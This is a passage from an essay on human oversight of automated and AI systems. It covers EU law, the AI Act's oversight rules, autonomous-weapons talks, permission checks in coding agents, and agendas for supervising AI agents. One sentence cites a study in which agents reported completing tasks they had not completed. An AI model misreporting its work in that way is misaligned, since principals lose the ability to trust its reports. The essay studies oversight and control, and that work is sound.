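In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how much such a person has to contribute. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could have said that its own staff made the decision. The court held that producing the score is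 itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a clerk is still a gate if the refusal takes effect only when she signs it. They treat whether a score legally counts as a decision as a separate question. The court gave less weight to whether the process needed the clerk than to how far the score determined what she did.

That is a better test of human control, but it is open to Green's objection that people ought to agree with an accurate algorithm most of the time. The court set no percentage, so lenders have to guess how much disagreement is enough, and some may encourage overrides that make their decisions worse.

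### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 sets a different requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, as well as many medical devices. Baum and Laux argue that the article mainly concerns a human on the loop, who doesn't have to approve each output but must be prepared and able to step in.

Its opening paragraphs set out the purpose and divide up the work:

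- Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1).
- Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2).
- The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them into the system where that is feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place (paragraph 3).

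Paragraph 4 lists what the supervisor must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to the program that sorts head CT scans.

| The supervisor must be able to | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it overlooks small bleeds in older patients, and can check whether this is happening |
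| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a "low risk" label too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the program means by a 70% probability of a bleed |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can move a scan to the front of the queue |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch it off, and the scans go back to the order in which they arrived |

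The list covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, knowledge and power, fairly well. It does little for self-control beyond the clause on automation bias, and nothing for the supervisor's intentions. Article 26 partly fills these gaps by requiring deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Managers who banned overrides, like those in the Polish job centres, would have found the ban harder to defend under this article.

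Paragraph 5, the strictest, covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds most if the two people judge independently. If they look at the same pair of blurred photographs, they may well make the same mistake. EU or national law may drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the uses in which a wrong match can do the most harm, if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

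A company may have to satisfy both laws. Suppose a hiring program rejects applicants by itself while a trained manager watches the results and can reverse any of them. That arrangement could comply with Article 14, but the rejections would still be solely automated, so Article 22 would forbid them unless an exception applied. If the manager instead had to approve each rejection, the company could argue that the rejections were not solely automated, but it would still have to show that she understood the program well enough to supervise it.

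These requirements haven't changed hiring yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

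Unusually for a law, the EU's AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, finds the clause modest because it requires the provider to enable supervisors to be aware of the bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act puts too much of the burden on providers. Automation bias depends partly on the design of the screen, which the provider controls, but also on workload, time pressure and what happens to staff who disagree with the program. A provider could put an excellent warning in the manual and sell the program to a hospital that gives its radiologists 30 seconds per scan. Enforcement is also difficult. If a radiologist follows a wrong output, an inspector would find it hard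 to establish whether she was unaware of the bias, knew about it and succumbed anyway, or made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can improve as the evidence does.

The criticism seems right, given how little training and instructions have done to prevent the bias in experiments. The clause is also one-sided, because it warns only against relying too much on a system. In the clinical studies where the machine was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors lost more accuracy by sticking to their own wrong answers than by giving up right ones. A supervisor who heeded the warning might stick to wrong answers more often.

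### How would an inspector check?

Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two unsatisfactory methods. An inspector can use a checklist, which might include whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor attended the training. This is cheap and simple, but a hospital could satisfy every item and still have a supervisor who catches almost no errors. The inspector can instead run an experiment to find out whether the supervision works, but this takes time, money and skilled participants.

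To illustrate the scale of the second option, suppose a hospital plants 50 errors among the program's outputs and a radiologist catches 40. Her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the test can't distinguish a mediocre supervisor from a very good one. Without planted errors, if the program errs once in 1,000 outputs, the hospital would need about 50,000 outputs to get the same amount of evidence. The result would apply only to one radiologist using one version of the program in one department.

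Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that it is also unclear when an organisation should repeat such a test, since the program, the staff and the patients all change. And it is hard to set a numerical threshold for "effective", because the right one depends on how much harm the mistakes cause. They see this as a general problem for regulators who are used to checking products and now have to check products together with the people who use them.

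A sensible compromise would be to use the checklist everywhere and run experiments only where a missed error does serious harm. Like Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, the checklist is better at showing that supervision will fail than that it will work.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The paper describes judgment as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which doesn't require controlling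 it by hand.

The phrase is vague, but the directive attaches more specific duties to it:

- The armed forces must provide training and doctrine that help operators understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must find its controls easy to understand.
- Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt to it. They must repeat the tests if its way of operating changes, for example through machine learning.
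- The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.
- Senior officials must approve the covered weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

The duty to break off or ask deals with the weak point of control exercised in advance, which is that the commander's judgment goes out of date. A limit on time and area doesn't ensure the commander was right about who would be there, but it restricts how long and how widely a mistake can do damage.

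The directive also has limits. It is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", although Congress now requires notice of any waiver. The directive doesn't forbid a weapon merely because it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement; the officials only have to be satisfied that it meets the standard.

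### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would restrict what autonomous weapons may attack and regulate how people control them. The ICRC's August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed two additions to the text that diplomats were discussing in Geneva.

One proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Those attacks could hit soldiers as well as civilians, because a soldier who was a lawful target when the commander launched the weapon may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time it reaches him. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would get hold of them.

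The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target while it carries them, but an hour later it may be taking children to school. A tank remains a military object, so a judgment made before launch is more likely to still be correct when the weapon strikes. Wood's anti-tank weapon could still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so the ICRC also insists on testing and predictability, which it calls essential to making human control meaningful.

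### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any party can block a text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

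The wording on human control changed during the talks. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the final version the following September as requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. He added that the report specifies how people exercise both. Read literally, "human" now describes only the judgment, which could leave room for control by something other than a person. The chair didn't suggest that anyone intended this, but drafters rarely reorder a contested phrase for style alone. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held alongside the talks whose title included "the Retreat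 from 'Meaningful'".

A smaller change, about whether people understand the weapon, may matter more. An earlier draft would have had states ensure that they do. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text calls only for a weapon that "can be understood". That is easier to check, because an inspector can examine a manual more easily than find out what an officer understands. But a weapon that meets this standard may still be given to a commander who doesn't understand it.

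The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is stricter because it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair also said that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they picked out the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they only specify a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A weapon sent to destroy any armoured vehicle in a grid square would therefore fall under the definition, even though Wood would say that the commander meant to attack each vehicle. The definition doesn't ban such a weapon, but it makes the other elements relevant to it.

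In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked states whether the law always requires people to control a weapon directly while it selects and attacks a target, or whether they can sometimes exercise that control beforehand. Türkiye answered just before the group adopted the report, saying it understood the wording neither to create a new legal standard nor to require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The chair agreed to record this statement, but that doesn't make it the group's view. Horowitz and Scharre described the same disagreement in 2015, over whether human control is a new rule or only a way of complying with existing rules.

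Supporters of a treaty accepted the report without much enthusiasm. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

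### The November review conference

The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Jurist reports that they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting is finished. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The group is due to meet in March 2027 and again in August and September.

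Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria had warned in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiating such an instrument.

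The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September it had said that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, partly because the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Türkiye had also opposed a binding instrument. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits China to very little.

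Russia has called human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Almost any arrangement could then qualify, including an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on. The American preference for flexibility is easier to defend, because no single level of control would suit both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town. But flexible requirements can still be binding, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act shows.

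The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have agreed to write something, which they had not done in more than ten years of talks, but those that oppose a treaty can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

### Does the person have to be effective?

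Although these texts differ in legal force, all except Article 22 assign most of the work to people other than the supervisor, such as those who design the system, test it and train its users. The texts also let the required amount of control vary with the circumstances. The American directive calls for "appropriate" levels of judgment, and the AI Act calls for measures that are "appropriate and proportionate".

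Nearly all of these texts require more than a person's presence. The guidance on Article 22 rules out token involvement, and the directive requires operators to have training and controls they can understand. Article 14 goes furthest, since it is binding and uses the word "effectively", but it requires only that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A provider could comply by supplying clear information and a working override, and a hospital by assigning a trained radiologist with enough time, even if she then missed half of the program's errors. None of the texts sets a share of errors that the supervisor must catch or requires evidence that her interventions do more good than harm.

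There are decent reasons for this. A legislator can't choose a single detection rate that suits hiring, cancer screening and border control, and a company can't fully control how well its employees judge. But regulators could require organisations to measure and report how often their supervisors catch planted errors and how often they wrongly overrule the system, without setting a pass mark. Green's proposal that agencies show evidence before they adopt an algorithm would go further.

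The ICRC's two additions forbid the attacks in which a commander's judgment is most likely to be out of date when the weapon strikes. An inspector could check much of this from the weapon's list of permitted targets, and the additions don't depend on showing that the commander supervises well.

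## What is left for people when systems are faster or more accurate?

Limits set in advance, like those the ICRC proposed, give people some control over a weapon that nobody can watch or recall. AI agents now raise a similar difficulty in office work. These systems pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or running code, and may take dozens an hour. A person who has to approve every action may as well do the work herself, but if she only checks the totals at the end of the week, she will be too late to prevent any harm.

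That is a problem of speed and volume, which more time would solve, but time may not help when a system judges better than its supervisor. A doctor who is less accurate than a diagnostic program can make the results worse no matter how long she studies the case.

### How people supervise coding agents

Much of the field data on agents concerns Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software on its user's computer. Its default settings used to require the user to approve each action, though users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts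 working until it stops.) These users had moved from approving actions in advance to interrupting the agent as it worked, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from a gate to a switch.

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, which may be true of some. But people who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to change anything, so the rate would probably rise even if they paid no more attention than before. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't measure how many serious mistakes people missed.

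An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured this more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one request for permission displayed a clearly dangerous command. An automated check, which blocks destructive or irreversible actions, judged the same commands. This table follows from the published totals:

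| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Letting either of them block a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, a gain of just over half a percentage point. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

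Anthropic published these figures in its announcement that the check would replace manual approval as the default. The testers weren't working on code they cared about, and the company didn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. Its data show that real users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little.

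The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task. Many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety, but people evidently consider a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve.

### An agenda for a secretary

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the work of supervising an agent to before and after it acts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students. Each refusal fits her proximal reasons, the immediate ones for declining a meeting, and none would have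 looked wrong to her. But she would never have agreed to the overall pattern, which conflicts with her distal reasons, including her duty to supervise her students.

A human secretary would probably learn that students are important from conversation and from knowing how universities work. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to learn this way, so its principal, the person it acts for, has to state her reasons explicitly. They call this set of stated reasons a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the table illustrates with invented entries.

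| Part of the agenda | What it covers | For the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Keep the calendar workable, with supervision ahead of press interviews |
| Authorisation boundaries | What it may and may not do | It may decline meetings, but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students often ask late, and a refusal costs them more than it costs a journalist |
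| Escalation triggers | When to hand the decision back | It is about to refuse the same student twice in a month |

The agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because nobody can list every exception. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but that default doesn't apply if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. The agenda should therefore record the reasons behind each default, so that the agent can use them to handle new cases.

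Writing the agenda down doesn't make the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons, build limits into how it makes decisions, and place outside restrictions on what it can access, such as by keeping it out of the folder of manuscripts. Anthropic's check is a simple outside restriction. Its designers intended it never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside address. It also has a basic escalation trigger, which requires the user to approve actions by hand again after the check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

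The work then becomes a cycle in which the principal specifies the agenda, the agent acts, and she inspects the record and revises the agenda. Among Sheridan's five functions, much of the work shifts from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning. When she inspects the record, she may find that she holds a standard she never wrote down, or that the agenda didn't settle which of two considerations should take priority. Inspection also gives the students a chance to object.

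Inspection seems the weakest part of the proposal. At 30 items an hour, the agent would handle 1,200 in a 40-hour week. The principal would need ten hours to check them at 30 seconds each, so she would have to rely on summaries. A count of refusals by type of correspondent would reveal the problem with students at once, but only if somebody thought to sort them that way. Baum and colleagues accept that the cycle demands a lot of attention, and that principals will need good tools and protected time.

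They identify four ways in which the arrangement can fail, and each affects who has to answer for the result:

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The principal never mentioned students | The principal |
| Translation: the system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | It reduces "protect supervision" to accepting any email with that word in the subject line | The provider |
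| Compliance: the agent doesn't act on the agenda | It forwards a manuscript that the agenda told it to keep private | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody reads the record against the agenda | The logs pile up unread | The principal, or the provider if the logs are unreadable |

Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these demands. In one study they cite, agents reported completing tasks they hadn't completed, which would mislead any principal who checked only those reports. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they can't supervise it effectively. Their paper is philosophical and contains no experiment, so whether principals who keep such an agenda prevent more harm than those who don't is an open question.

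### Answerable regardless of fault

Suppose the principal wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the record carefully, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias would find a responsibility gap here. Baum and colleagues claim that she is answerable anyway, meaning that the people whose draft leaked are entitled to an explanation from her. Blame becomes an issue only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

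One argument starts from the duties that come with people's roles. Drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, and surgeons against harm during operations. Someone who uses an agent to run a research group has a similar duty to her students and collaborators, which she carries out by setting and revising the agenda. If a harm occurs that her role required her to guard against, she must account for it even if she did nothing wrong.

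The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody can respond to a danger they couldn't have foreseen. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes a chance to respond when acting from an earlier chance to take precautions. The principal couldn't have foreseen this leak, but she knew that drafts can leak and could have taken precautions.

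The reply works well for leaks, which anyone with confidential papers should expect, but it is less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. To make the principal answerable for that, we would have to define her duty so broadly, perhaps as preventing harm to colleagues, that it would cover almost anything.

The agent's provider may be answerable for the same leak. For Baum and colleagues, one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's, so each owes a full explanation. This leaves open who pays. Their account fits the view that blame should depend on control but the duty to explain need not.

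Baum and colleagues also consider whether their account makes too much depend on luck. Suppose two heads of research groups write the same agenda with the same care, and only one gets an unusual request that the agenda doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues reply that a principal's answerability doesn't depend on how things turn out. Luck affects only whether her answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or neither, and accepting some luck is part of taking on a role. That protects the unlucky head from blame, at least in theory. But the lucky one will probably never have to explain anything, and in many workplaces having to explain yourself to an injured colleague already feels like punishment. An employer could narrow the difference by reviewing a sample of all agendas, including those that haven't led to harm.

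A more serious objection is that agendas, inspection records and revisions may create an illusion of control, because a company could produce them all without changing what its agent does. Baum and colleagues concede they can't rule this out, but think people could recognise it. A real agenda gives reasons, and a real inspection looks at patterns of action. The principal also has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

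The last point is the best, because it gives her a motive to take the work seriously. The other two are weak, since an AI system can write a well-reasoned agenda and a plausible inspection report in a few minutes. A more informative test would be to change one line of the agenda in a trial run, perhaps by putting journalists ahead of students, and see whether the agent behaves differently. An auditor could also plant some forbidden actions in the record and count how many the principal finds.

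### Command or teamwork?

Military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong word for this kind of relationship. In their view, the term assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail, and it keeps armed forces from gaining advantages. Their alternative draws on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. Australian doctrine, which they quote, treats command as a matter of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how units carry out their orders.

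Mission command is close in content to anticipatory oversight. A commander's intent plays much the same role as an agenda's purposes, and the limits on a mission correspond to the agenda's boundaries. But mission command also relies on mutual trust and shared understanding, which Baum and colleagues think people can't count on with an AI agent. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts.

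Their criticism of "control" is fair only for the strictest interpretations of the term. Tracking and tracing never required anyone to manage each action, and van Diggelen and colleagues count setting a goal as a form of control. The word "command" may also hide a problem. When an officer delegates to a sergeant, the sergeant takes on some of the responsibility and can face trial for what he does with it. A robot can't, so the officer alone has to answer for choices she deliberately left open, and calling this command gives her no more influence over them.

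In *Human control of AI systems* (2024), Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo compared supervision with human-machine teaming, mainly in defence and security, for systems built on large general-purpose models whose behaviour is hard to predict. They concluded that we should understand control as something people and machines produce together, as well as something people exercise by supervising.

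Shared work has a clear advantage over supervision because a person who takes part keeps the understanding that people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment lost under full automation. But it has to go at a pace the person can manage, and Chiodo and colleagues found that close interaction makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused a mistake. Shared work would suit an analyst who spends an afternoon preparing a plan with a program. Command, or an agenda, is better suited to an agent that answers 30 messages an hour.

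### When the machine is more accurate

None of these arrangements helps much if the person's judgment is worse than the machine's. Microsoft AI's recent study in *Science*, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), compares physicians with AI systems on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, explains that the physician or AI system starts with a short summary and must request each further finding from a separate model that holds the rest of the record. The score includes both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the cost of visits and tests.

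*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, by the Korean journalist 박 (2026), describes a Microsoft system that coordinates several AI agents acting as a panel of doctors. The system diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without help and 36% for physicians using textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

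The comparison somewhat favors the system. The physicians in the study were generalists working alone (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026), whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. The study was also a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

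But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result from another study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital. In one case it describes, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI model read the records and correctly suspected lupus, which can inflame the heart.

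We can estimate what a physician might add to Microsoft's system if we assume that her mistakes are independent of its mistakes. On the hardest cases, with her reference materials, the two would divide up as follows:

- Both are right in 30% of cases (0.83 × 0.36).
- Only the system is right in 53% (0.83 × 0.64).
- Only the physician is right in 6% (0.17 × 0.36).
- Both are wrong in 11% (0.17 × 0.64).

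She could raise the accuracy from 83% to 89% if she always knew whom to believe. But this is an extreme case of the dominance trap: to improve on the system at all, she would have to be nearly nine times as likely to keep her own answer when it is right as when it is wrong (53 ÷ 6). On the emergency cases, the required ratio is about 4.5. If she kept half of her answers regardless of whether they were right, overall accuracy would fall to about 60%. Her real prospects are probably worse, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her too.

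### Should the less accurate person stay?

The case for taking the final say away from people is that if a hospital leaves it with doctors, knowing that their corrections make diagnoses less accurate, some patients will get the wrong treatment. The evidence that human corrections reduce accuracy is good for tasks that have a right answer, especially where the person has no information the machine lacks. It includes the knee study, the average results in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews, and now the results from Anthropic's testers.

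However, this evidence only concerns who should have the last word in each case. Someone still has to choose the program, set its limits and check the overall results. A less accurate person can also help in individual cases if she may overrule the program in only one direction. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who could block what the check allowed, but not allow what it blocked, would have stopped 6 more dangerous commands without letting any others through. This would have taken her time and caused some false alarms.

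The most common argument for keeping people is that they can catch rare failures. A single faulty update could cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses a program, while doctors' mistakes are more varied. The best evidence that people can make up for a faulty system comes from the Allegheny study, where call workers had information that didn't come from the program. People who only approve a program's outputs are much less likely to help. Hospitals that worry about rare failures should keep people who have their own sources of information, along with someone who watches for changes in the overall error rate.

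Another argument is that accuracy leaves out things that matter. Microsoft's score measures correct diagnoses and the cost of reaching them, but not whether an 85-year-old wants a painful biopsy for a disease that may never trouble him. No accuracy figure could refute this argument, because it concerns what to do once we know the facts. But it supports asking the patient more than it supports letting the doctor overrule the diagnosis. People also don't reliably apply the values that a system leaves out, as the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

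People may also be entitled to a human decision, even a less accurate one. A defendant could reasonably object to a program choosing his sentence, however well it predicts reoffending. This claim rests on moral argument. Surveys could measure whether people accept machine decisions, but people sometimes accept things they shouldn't. Strict answerability suggests that someone can owe the defendant an explanation without having made the decision, and a right of appeal to a person who can change the result would meet much of the remaining demand for a human decision. It wouldn't meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to a machine deciding to kill, because the person killed couldn't appeal.

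Preserving skill is the reason with the most direct evidence, though that evidence is limited. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for finding growths. In examinations without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop, but the drop is what Bainbridge would have predicted. A loss of skill would matter most when the system is unavailable or the hospital needs someone to judge whether a new version works well.

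Such a loss isn't inevitable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which lists deskilling among the gradual harms of agents, argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system, whatever it is capable of. Hospitals have a similar choice, and they can preserve doctors' skill without giving them the last word. A hospital could have doctors diagnose one case in ten before they see the program's answer, and normally still act on the program's answer. This would take some of the doctors' time, but they would stay in practice, and the hospital would learn which kinds of case they get right when the program is wrong. It could then give them the final say in those cases.
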